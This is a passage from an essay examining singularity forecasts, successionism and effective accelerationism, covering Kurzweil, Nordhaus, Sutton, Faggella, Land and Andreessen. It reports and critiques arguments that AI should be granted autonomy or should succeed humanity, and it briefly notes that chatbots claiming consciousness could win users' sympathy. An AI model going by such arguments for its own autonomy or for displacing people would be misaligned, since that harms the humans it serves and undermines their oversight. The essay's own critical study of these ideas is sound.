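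Four successful handovers from one technology to the next don't guarantee a fifth. Becker's example is the human speed record. Steam trains overtook horses around 1830, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets then took over in turn, until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on 26 May 1969. Nobody has gone faster since. Carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon either. Engineers still fit more transistors into each package, but the engineer Tsu-Jae King Liu told Becker that the cost of each transistor has risen in the latest generations, and a chart of computing per dollar depends on that cost. Ordinary personal computers perform about a trillion operations per second, some 20,000 times fewer than Kurzweil predicted for 2023. Graphics chips, on which most AI runs, perform far more per dollar but still fall short of his prediction.

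There is also direct evidence against the fixed k in his model. Becker cites a 2020 study by economists at Stanford and MIT, who found that keeping Moore's law on course took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. In Kurzweil's model, growth accelerates as more resources go in, but here the pace only held steady despite the added effort.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus asks what an approaching singularity would look like in the national accounts. Cheap computing need not transform an economy, because people still need food, and production still needs labour, energy and materials. In his model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when one becomes cheaper. If it is above 1, "information capital" (computers and software) takes a growing share of all inputs as its price falls. The economy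 increasingly consists of machines that produce more machines, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth, however fast computers become.

He runs a simulation in which the workforce stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. He then applies six tests to American data series, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

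| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, too uncertain to call | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
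| Information capital is a growing share of all capital | Growing slowly | Positive |
| Hidden gains from IT appear as rising productivity in other industries | No broad rise | Negative |

For the two positive tests, he estimates when each trend would reach the level associated with economic growth of 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity. In the simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was around 40%, and at its recent rate of increase it would reach 80% in about 2100. The other trend would take more than a century to reach its required level.

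The tests are good evidence that no economic singularity had begun by the mid-2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2040s. Nordhaus extends slow trends in a straight line, whereas the hypothesis is that they will accelerate, and even in his simulation growth looks unremarkable for decades before it takes off. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the paper, asks readers whether tests of this kind are a good guide to AI timelines. The tests bear mainly on Kurzweil's date of 2045. An early reader of Nordhaus's paper remarked that businesses take years or decades to learn to use technologies like steam and electricity, so a machine could match humans in 2029 and still take a long time to affect productivity figures.

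### The 2029 forecast in late 2026

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI looks far better now than when he made it. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's January 2026 table, "Time Horizon 1.1", gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026, "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" gave 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR does not trust its tests beyond 16 hours. That is at least eight doublings in about three years. In 2024 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Becker quotes in his chapter, warned that a new "AI winter" might be just around the corner, but it has not come.

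Completing long tasks in a test is still some way short of doing everything a human can. "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI" (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's research agents completed. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus showed forecasts of August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 once seemed extravagant but is now fairly ordinary, since it falls between those two dates.

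Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029. In TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, an account of a podcast interview, he contrasts it with Elon Musk's 2026 and says that people "really won't be convinced in 2026". His definition of the milestone has been less consistent. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave 2029 as the year computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He told Science Friday that he had predicted both this and AGI. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary, he now requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them, which is a higher standard than before.

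His overall record of predictions is harder to score. He said in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. But in *Accelerating Intelligence*, he expected that by 2009 "computers will disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images onto our retinas. He rated his own accuracy at 86% in 2010, while some independent reviewers put it much lower.

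If the 2029 forecast proves right, it will be only partly for the reasons he gave. Nobody has copied the brain's design, and Becker finds that scans of living brains are not noticeably sharper than in 2000. The systems that made the forecast plausible learned mostly from huge amounts of text. Kurzweil mentioned this route in 2001, writing that networks would learn to read and then work through the world's literature, but he considered brain scanning more promising. Cheap computing, which the law predicted, helps with either route.

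### Is it a religion?

Some scholars think the appeal of these ideas is religious. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, argues in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that writers such as Kurzweil and Hans Moravec reproduce the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. Both kinds of writing describe a flawed present that is about to end and a new world in which people leave their failing bodies for better ones. The historian David Noble had argued more broadly in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors have hoped for centuries that technology would restore the perfection humans lost in the Fall.

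Those who liken Kurzweil's ideas to religion can point to plenty in his work. He promises an end to ageing, hopes to bring back his father, and divides history into six epochs. In the last, which he calls "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads through space and turns matter into computers. Others in the movement noticed the likeness early. Becker quotes Vinge, who in 1986 called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendent events, as the year 2000 approached, coincided with what he took to be objective evidence of a singularity. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* is more hostile and compares the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite stake outweighs everything else. That comparison mainly targets people who fear superintelligence, and it fits Kurzweil badly because he thinks the singularity is close to certain.

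In 2005, Kurzweil accepted that his ideas had similarities to religion but said he had not been looking for a substitute for faith. He said he had begun studying trends to work out when the technology for his inventions would be ready. According to Becker, he has elsewhere traced his interest in the future to his father's death. Both accounts may be true, but the second gives more support to Geraci's argument.

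A claim's resemblance to religion does not show that it is false. The gospels tell of blind people receiving their sight, and surgeons now restore sight by removing cataracts. If a historian traced cataract surgery to a Christian longing for miracles, a patient would still have to look at the results to learn whether it worked. Likewise, whether Kurzweil's forecasts come true depends on chips, software and clinical trials.

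The religious reading of Kurzweil is more useful as a warning about which of his claims to check. Someone who badly wants a conclusion may accept weaker evidence for it, and Kurzweil's evidence is weakest on ageing and the goodwill of machines, where he has the most to hope for. Over two years, he moved his date for longevity escape velocity from 2030 to about 2032, but he hasn't changed his date for AGI since 1999.

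## People who want machines to succeed humanity

Kurzweil calls the future he hopes for a human civilisation, although nearly all of its intelligence would be non-biological. Successionists don't need the future civilisation to be human, and some don't mind if no humans remain. Successionism is decades older than today's AI companies. Its most eminent defender, Richard Sutton, won the 2024 Turing Award, which is often called the Nobel Prize of computing.

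### From mind children to worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that humans pass on culture as well as genes, and that culture would soon be able to carry on without the genes because the machines would inherit it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes Moravec as saying he is less alarmed than many people because the machines would be "ourselves in more potent form".

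Moravec also thought that people could join their descendants. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time, simulates each layer on a computer, checks that the simulation behaves like the original and then removes the tissue. At the end the skull is empty and, according to Moravec, the patient is in the computer. He believed that a person is a pattern that survives a change of material, so someone could become one of humanity's successors without dying.

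Moravec's handover is fairly peaceful. As Finney (1997) described it in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a post to the Extropians' mailing list, the machines move into space and leave the Earth alone for some time. Finney was comparing it with the views of Hugo de Garis, a builder of artificial brains who expected a war.

*The Artilect War*, a short paper by de Garis with the same title as his 2005 book, uses "artilect" to mean a godlike artificial intellect. Using much the same method as Kurzweil, he estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom could perform about 10⁴⁰, and one the size of an asteroid 10⁵². He expected storage to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such device exists. The figures measure only switching speed, and he concedes that neuroscientists would have to discover how to turn speed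 into intelligence.

De Garis predicts that people will divide over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" will want to, partly because human concerns look pathetic beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and partly because building gods would satisfy a religious impulse in people who have given up religion. "Terrans" will want to stop them, since artilects might come to see humans as pests. "Cyborgs" will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, but the Terrans will treat them as Cosmists. De Garis thinks the Terrans will have to strike first, while the machines can still be beaten, and that billions of people will die. He gets that number by extending a curve through the death tolls of the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars, which is very little evidence for a forecast about the late twenty-first century.

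De Garis reports that he usually ended his talks with a vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe humanity out. Audiences split about evenly, or 60 to 40 one way or the other. These votes are weak evidence of support for successionism, because he gives no number of talks or voters, and the voters had come to hear about godlike machines. He also asked about accepting a risk, so Halima, who wants superintelligence to cure her disease, could vote yes if she thought the risk was small, and de Garis would count her as a Cosmist. He says that most people, himself included, are highly ambivalent. He was directing a four-year project to build an artificial brain in China, but said he truly feared for his grandchildren.

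Sutton is much more cheerful. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a July 2023 talk in which he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Turing Post quotes a milder version, in which the successors would be "technologically enhanced humans and then AIs". Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that, in a 2023 discussion on whether AI should always be aligned with human values, Sutton said it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI systems autonomy one day.

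He gave his fullest argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation controls the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

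Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable, and he encourages people to feel good about it. He calls plants, animals and humans "replicators" because they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He argues that a designer who understands a mind can change it, and that the minds people design will design others. He ranks the arrival of designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He recommended embracing that step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" in a February talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026).

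Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, asks what kind of machine would deserve to take over. His podcast covers how people should "define and create a worthy successor" (Faggella, *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*). In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject in New York. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether people should let AI carry the flame if AI could spread it much further.

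### What Larry Page is supposed to have said

Google co-founder Larry Page is probably the most powerful person with a reputation as a successionist. That reputation comes mainly from a quarrel with Elon Musk. Business Insider (2023), following the New York Times, places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party, in Napa Valley in 2015. Page reportedly said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

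Musk has told the story many times. Fortune (2023) quotes an interview in which he recalled staying at Page's house and talking about AI safety late into the night, and said that Page wanted a "digital god" as soon as possible. Musk repeated the story in April 2026 as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that he traced the whole founding of OpenAI to the insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived.

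The argument almost certainly happened. Musk has described it under oath. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he watched the two men argue at a party, reported the same insult in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), years before the lawsuit. The conflicting dates may come from faulty memory or from more than one argument.

The remark about extinction has much weaker support. It seems to come only from Musk, who had an interest in persuading the jury that he founded OpenAI to protect humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he acknowledged having his own for-profit AI company. Page doesn't appear to have given his version in public. If he did talk about humans merging with machines, his view may have been closer to Kurzweil's than to Sutton's.

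### Does species matter?

The successionists give different reasons, but most of their reasoning fits one argument:

1. What matters about a being is its intelligence or its experience, whatever its species.
2. Machines can have more of this than humans.
3. Machines will replace humans sooner or later anyway, as the natural next step in evolution.
4. So people should welcome the replacement.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to liken the mistreatment of animals to racism, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous. Singer argues that if a pig and a child are in equal pain, it is arbitrary to care less about the pig merely because it is a pig. "Speciesist" is an insult only to someone who accepts this premise. By the same reasoning, if a machine could suffer, it would be arbitrary to ignore its suffering because it runs on silicon.

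But the principle protects humans too. A person who objects to humans killing pigs for pleasure can hardly be indifferent to machines killing eight billion humans. The principle is also much more convincing when applied to experience than to intelligence. A professor's broken leg is no worse than a toddler's, and few people think that a clever person's life counts for more than a slow person's. Faggella has written of a successor that is "above man as man is above rodents". If he means that it would be more intelligent, that doesn't justify replacing humanity with it.

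To justify replacement, a successionist also has to hold that creating one being can make up for the loss of another. A person-affecting view rules this out, because the new being would not have missed anything if nobody had created it. An impersonal view can allow it. Suppose eight billion humans each have a life worth 1, and 80 billion machines would each have a life worth 2. Replacing the humans with the machines raises the total value from 8 billion to 160 billion, but it would be 168 billion if both groups lived.

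Even by this calculation, replacing humanity is better only if humans take up resources that machines would put to better use. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. Machines that spread through space, as Moravec expected, would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to humans. A successionist could accept this and object only to keeping superior minds under human control forever. That position is more attractive, but it no longer requires humanity to end.

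### Would the successors feel anything?

Machines already outperform people at many intellectual tasks, and no known law of nature prevents them from outperforming people at the rest. Nobody knows whether machines can have experiences, and there is no accepted test. Their own statements are poor evidence, because language models learn from text in which people constantly describe their feelings, and could produce the same descriptions without feeling anything. Kulveit points out that commercial pressure has the opposite effect, since companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious.

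If the successors had no experiences, the future would contain a great deal of activity but nobody to enjoy it, and Good valued such a world at zero. In Faggella's metaphor, these successors would be a torch that looks lit but carries no flame.

Successionists can use Moravec's thought experiment to argue that machines could be conscious. A surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer, one sliver at a time. If the patient kept talking normally throughout, it would be hard to say at which sliver they stopped being conscious. This is a good reason to think a machine that reproduced the workings of a human brain in detail could be conscious. It is a much weaker reason to think so of machines designed differently, including today's leading systems, which are not copies of brains.

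Faggella can answer the objection in principle by making consciousness a condition of being worthy, but somebody would have to check that the machine met the condition before handing the world over to it, and at present nobody can. A researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that the human spirit would live on because AI systems had learned from human text. But libraries also preserve human text, and few people would accept human extinction just because the libraries survived.

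### From inevitable to good

Patel told Sutton that he agreed with all four steps of Sutton's argument but still worried about the result. His position is consistent because the steps only predict that succession will happen. People can accept that prediction and still regard succession as a catastrophe, just as they can accept that everyone now alive will die without thinking death is good.

The forecast is open to doubt. The first step is true, but governments have sometimes stopped a profitable activity without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to give up, because industry found cheap substitutes for those chemicals and a country that gave up AI might lose a war. De Garis likewise says that no defence ministry can risk letting its rival get ahead. But he also expects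 the Terrans to be strong enough to fight a world war over the question, so they might win it.

The last step has some support from history, since humans dominate chimpanzees largely because humans are cleverer. Within human societies, though, the cleverest people often do not rule. Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than "machines will replace us", because it allows for augmented humans and leaves open what happens to everyone else, who could lose power without ceasing to exist.

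Believing that succession is inevitable can still affect what people do, because if somebody is going to build the successor, it may be better to build it oneself. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who think that people can either speed up the revolution themselves or leave someone else to start it. But people who choose when a thing happens, and who does it, can often influence how it turns out. Sutton himself says that succession could turn out well or badly. If so, anyone who cares about the result has a reason to work on making a good outcome more likely.

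Kulveit thinks that successionists often switch between two claims. When pressed, they defend the claim that some form of succession might be desirable some day. They then go on as if they had defended a different claim, that whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it will be good. He accepts that a wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over after improving its own minds and institutions, but says that this would be very different from being pushed aside by competition.

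Calling the machines "children" is another way to argue that an inevitable succession is also good. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and most are glad of it. Patel objected that kinship isn't enough to make a succession good. The Nazis were human, he said, and people would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He wanted to give AI good values, as parents try to do for their children, without planning its whole life.

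Sutton replied by asking whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. He also said that people are free to see AIs as their offspring or as strangers. If so, the machines can't be welcomed on the grounds that they are our children, because someone who saw them as strangers would be making no mistake. His point about design also has a weakness. He is proud of minds whose makers understand them, but engineers train today's systems without fully understanding how they work. By his own distinction, that is more like having children than designing something, though he expects better methods to replace these systems.

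### Consent

Most people have not agreed to give up their place to machines, and they would very likely refuse. Kulveit writes that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. De Garis imagines his Terrans making a similar complaint, that Cosmists who build an artilect risk the lives of everyone who wanted no part in it as well as their own, which may be theirs to risk.

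Sutton told Patel that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs, so their lack of control over AI would be nothing new. He called the present state of the world "pretty bad", which made him more open to change. He also warned against entitlement, the feeling that because humans were here first, things should always go their way.

These replies are somewhat persuasive against a person who wants to set the values of every future generation, but much less so against one who only wants to go on living. If a government builds a dam that will flood a village, telling the villagers that they never had much say in politics doesn't answer their complaint.

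Later in the interview Sutton seemed to grant the main point, saying it was very important that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". We can imagine succession on those terms. If every couple freely decided to have one child, the population would halve with each generation, and eight billion people would dwindle to one after 33 generations, or about a thousand years. Machines could take over gradually, and nobody would have killed or deceived anyone. Some people would still find that future sad, but they couldn't object to it on grounds of consent.

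A handover in the next few decades would be different, because many people now alive would live to see it and a single company could begin it without asking them. Sutton opposes most ways of preventing that. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports a lecture in Singapore in which he said that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", and that central authorities may abuse their power. That fear is reasonable, and it would apply to any world body strong enough to ban AI. But if nobody has the power to stop a developer, it is hard to see how people's refusal of succession could have any effect.

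### Wanting succession and accepting it

Someone who wants machines to succeed humanity would refuse to sign a treaty that was certain to let humans carry on indefinitely, with helpful machines that never take over. The treaty would prevent something better from replacing humanity, which is a reason to refuse for those who want succession but not for those who merely accept it.

Faggella would presumably refuse to sign the treaty. He told his symposium that trying to preserve the species as it is would be silly, and he has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. The philosopher Nick Land would refuse too, since he finds a future without humans "something joyous", as Vincent Lê puts it in an essay quoted by Science and Culture. De Garis might well sign, because he fears the war so much. The AI company researcher who spoke of the human spirit said that on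 the cosmic level he was "okay with" humans not surviving, which is acceptance rather than desire. The answer that Musk attributes to Page is also acceptance. Sutton is harder to place. He calls AI an "unalloyed good" and would dislike the treaty because somebody would have to enforce it, but much of what he says is advice on how to feel about something he thinks nobody can prevent.

People who want succession don't necessarily want it soon. Sutton said in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create. He is still working on them, and his new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

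Faggella's standard is, if anything, a reason to delay. If a successor may carry consciousness through the universe for millions of years, taking another fifty years to choose the right one would lose almost nothing, and choosing badly could ruin everything that follows. Unlike Halima, who is 61 and ill, a successionist can wait fifty years, unless he thinks that humans will destroy themselves first or that governments will use the time to take permanent control of AI.

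### Why the idea spreads, and who holds it

Kulveit argues that successionism attracts people because it relieves a painful tension, and he leaves aside whether it is true. Many people who work on AI know the argument that much more powerful minds would be hard to control, yet they keep making AI more powerful and want to think of themselves as good. Other people are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread extinction, or want to be on the winning side of history. Successionism offers all of them a better story, in which the builder is a hero bringing a greater form of life into the world. Kulveit expects it to appeal most to people close to the AI companies, and to become more attractive as AGI approaches.

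He thinks the story draws on ideas people already hold, such as guilt about the environment and the campaign against racism. AI systems may also help spread it, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win a user's sympathy and protection.

The mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit supports it with quotations and offers no data on whether people who feel more of this tension are more likely to become successionists. Milder beliefs would relieve the tension equally well, such as the belief that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AGI first. Kulveit says that successionism is the less common solution. His reasoning also applies to opponents of successionism like him, since people who dread being replaced have a motive to find fault with every argument for it. He thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he needs the separate arguments in his appendix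 to support that view.

Reporters have recently found people in the industry who hold this view. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price. Price had divided AI researchers into optimists and doomers until he met a third type, who asked what was so bad about machines replacing people. He calls them "cheerful apocalyptics", and Sutton is his most distinguished example.

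At Faggella's symposium, Vox's reporter met staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The guests did not all agree. Some were transhumanists who wanted to enhance humanity and keep some version of it going. A biologist wanted AI to plan a merger with humans and then direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make it through. The reporter could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't check who made the most extreme remarks or how senior those people were.

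She concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. Her account shows that some people at leading companies take it seriously enough to spend a day on it, but people also go to such events out of curiosity, or to argue. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If he was right, successionism is rare even in the industry, and surveys of AI professionals are a better guide than attendance at this event to how many of them would accept human extinction.

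## Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a movement that began on Twitter in May 2022. Its followers want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible, and they oppose most attempts to regulate it. Some of its founders would be content for machines to succeed humanity. Others who use the label want cheap energy and cures for disease, and assume that humans will survive to benefit from them. Both groups take much of their vocabulary from the British philosopher Nick Land, who finds the prospect of a future without humans joyous.

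### Nick Land and the runaway machine

In the 1990s Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. Its members combined French theory with science fiction and the occult, and took a good deal of amphetamine. Land's writing from those years is difficult, probably on purpose. He wrote in *Meltdown*, an essay from the middle of the decade, that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". The essay describes an Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", in which markets learn to manufacture intelligence and governments struggle to regain control.

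About two decades later, Land explained his reasoning more plainly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He thinks capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows to a howl. Trade makes industry profitable, industry produces more to trade, and every round leaves more money for machines. Land calls mankind capitalism's "temporary host, not its master", because people are useful to this process as workers, inventors and customers only until machines can replace them.

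Land regards the market, which sets prices and moves resources without anyone in charge, as an artificial intelligence. The journalist Matthew d'Ancona reports Land's formula that "capitalism is AI". If Land is right, capitalism has been growing into superintelligence since the Renaissance, and the companies that believe they are inventing it are only the latest stage of that process.

The feedback is real, since profits from one generation of chips do pay for the next. But feedback can only grow as far as the system producing it allows, and Land gives no good reason to think that capitalism will get rid of people before it reaches such a limit. He also takes the direction of the process for granted and treats every law that restrains markets as merely slowing it, so it is hard to say what evidence could count against him.

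Unlike most people who predict human extinction, Land welcomes it. In *The no-human future*, an essay for Aeon, Vincent Lê (2026) traces this enthusiasm to Land's impatience with human vanity. Around 1988 Land hoped that a revolution against capitalism would stop people from thinking that the universe revolves around them. By 1993 he believed that capitalism would do this better, by producing an intelligence far greater than theirs.

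The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism" in 2010, as a criticism. Three years later Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to start a left-wing version, which would keep the technology and get rid of the capitalism. Land dismissed this as impossible, but he had made it impossible by definition, because he uses "capital" for whatever speeds society up. (Some white supremacists who hope to start a race war also call themselves accelerationists. Their idea is a different one.)

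The founders of e/acc kept Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, along with his "technocapital singularity" and his contempt for central control. They dropped his nihilism. Land thinks the process has no purpose except to grow, whereas they hope it will carry consciousness to the stars. In *Effective Accelerationism*, the blogger Xenogothic (2023), whose thinking Land's early work helped to shape, treats accelerationism as a kind of revolutionary feeling and finds it embarrassing that e/acc has none. Land does not sound much like a follower of e/acc. In October 2025 he told Monica Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that the acceleration people now feel isn't progress but "a kind of entropy with speed attached".

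### The argument from thermodynamics

Entropy, the measure of disorder that the Extropians hoped to defeat, is central to e/acc's own argument. "Beff Jezos", who announced the movement, is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He kept the pseudonym, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, until Forbes identified him in December 2023. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) (the second name is also a pseudonym) set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It goes roughly like this:

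1. Matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and to turn more of it into entropy. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has done so.
2. Life is an example. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up more energy, and evolution follows from this.
3. Intelligence does the same thing faster, because it lets a creature recognise useful patterns within its own lifetime.
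4. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, which makes it a form of intelligence too.
5. Nobody understands this system well enough to steer it from above, and people who try will suppress the variety it needs in order to adapt.
6. So people should help the process along towards the technocapital singularity. This is to follow the "will of the universe".

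The founders credit the physics to Jeremy England, who was at MIT when he published "Statistical Physics of Self-Replication" in 2013. His central result is an inequality:

ΔS ≥ ln [P(forward) / P(reverse)]

P(forward) is the probability that a system makes some change in a given time, such as one bacterium becoming two, and P(reverse) is the probability that it then changes back. ΔS is the total entropy the change produces in the system and its surroundings, measured in natural units. The harder a change is to undo, the more entropy it has to produce. If a molecule is a million times more likely to copy itself than the copy is to fall back into raw materials, copying must produce at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of entropy. Much of this entropy usually leaves as heat.

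England's inequality sets a minimum, but it doesn't imply that a system gains anything by exceeding it. A car needs a minimum amount of fuel to cross a desert, but burning more won't always take it farther, since the driver could burn the fuel outside the engine.

In 2015 England went further and proposed what he called dissipative adaptation. When light or another source of energy drives a collection of particles, some rearrangements absorb a lot of energy and shed it as heat. These are hard to undo, so they may accumulate until the particles look designed to absorb energy. He and his colleagues have found similar behaviour in computer simulations of chemical mixtures. This is interesting work on how lifelike order might begin, but it does not establish a law about civilisations.

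The founders misapply the physics when they use the word "exponentially". Under England's inequality, a change that produces 20 units of entropy can be up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times likelier than its reverse. The founders treat this as a comparison between different futures, in which the one that produces more entropy must be likelier. But to compare futures, they would also need to know how easily the system can reach each one. A diamond would release energy by turning into graphite, for example, but the change is so slow that no diamond ring has ever become graphite. England has also studied systems that don't move toward sources of energy. In 2021 he and his colleagues reported that swarms of simple robots tend to settle into the arrangements that jostle them least.

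Turning energy into entropy doesn't take intelligence either. A resting adult gives off about 100 watts of heat, and a large bonfire many thousands. If progress meant using up free energy as fast as possible, burning down the Amazon would count as progress. Verdon could answer that a civilisation spread among the stars would eventually use far more energy than any fire. It might, but England's result doesn't predict that matter will form such a civilisation or keep becoming more intelligent along the way. Bacteria have been dissipating energy for more than three billion years, and most of their descendants are still bacteria. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, which examines the founders' claim, calls it "somewhat memetically sticky", meaning it spreads fairly easily from person to person.

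Even if the physics were right, a tendency of matter, like Sutton's forecast of succession, wouldn't establish what is good. A reader who commented on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but the woman still has good reason to want treatment. Some accelerationists reply that fighting the universe is pointless, but if the outcome is inevitable, a movement to bring it about is pointless too. If people can change the outcome, they need some reason other than physics to prefer one outcome to another.

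The founders' case against central control is stronger. Planners often know much less than the people they plan for, as the Soviet economy showed. The *Notes* support this case with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. But natural selection works through the less fit dying out, which improves a population only if some members survive. So the theorem is a fair reason to let a hundred start-ups try a hundred ideas when at worst ninety-nine go bankrupt, but not to run an experiment that could kill everyone.

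In the *Notes*, the founders also tell readers not to worry that the machines that come after us will be "zombies", which think but have no experiences. They say zombies will be at a disadvantage against conscious intelligences, but don't explain why. Natural selection acts on what a creature does, so a zombie that did everything a conscious machine does would compete just as well. If consciousness used energy and brought no advantage, zombies would outcompete conscious machines.

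That leaves the founders with a preference for a universe with more intelligence and more consciousness. Many people share this preference, but like Faggella's hope for a worthy successor, it is not a reason to hurry.

### Andreessen's case: growth and lost lives

The investor Marc Andreessen has reasons to want AI developed quickly. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which lists Land, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". He borrows their phrase "techno-capital machine", but his argument does not depend on the movement's claims about thermodynamics.

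Andreessen begins by saying that economies grow because they have more people, use more natural resources or get better technology. Populations are levelling off in rich countries and resources are limited, so he argues that lasting growth has to come from technology. Small differences in growth compound, so after fifty years an economy that grows by 2% a year is 2.7 times as large, while one that grows by 3% is 4.4 times as large. Some people worry that the owners of the technology will keep the gains. Andreessen responds by citing Nordhaus, the economist who tested for a singularity, who estimated that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create.

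Andreessen also argues that AI could find cures and prevent accidents, so slowing it down lets people die whom it would have saved. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". Land sees humans as capitalism's host, but Andreessen is sure that humans are in charge of it and writes that the machine "works for us".

Andreessen is right that people overlook the harm that delay can do. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, newspapers report on the victims, but nobody can name the patients who died because a good drug came two years late. His best example is probably nuclear power. Countries that feared reactors kept burning coal, and coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have.

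But a good average record doesn't show that each new technology will be good, and the argument about lives depends on how dangerous AI is. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a delay that cut the chance of AI killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Andreessen can dismiss this comparison only if the risk is practically zero, and he thinks it is. In an essay earlier in 2023, he wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a machine doesn't have to be alive to pursue a goal that conflicts with ours.

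### Buterin's reply: build the defences first

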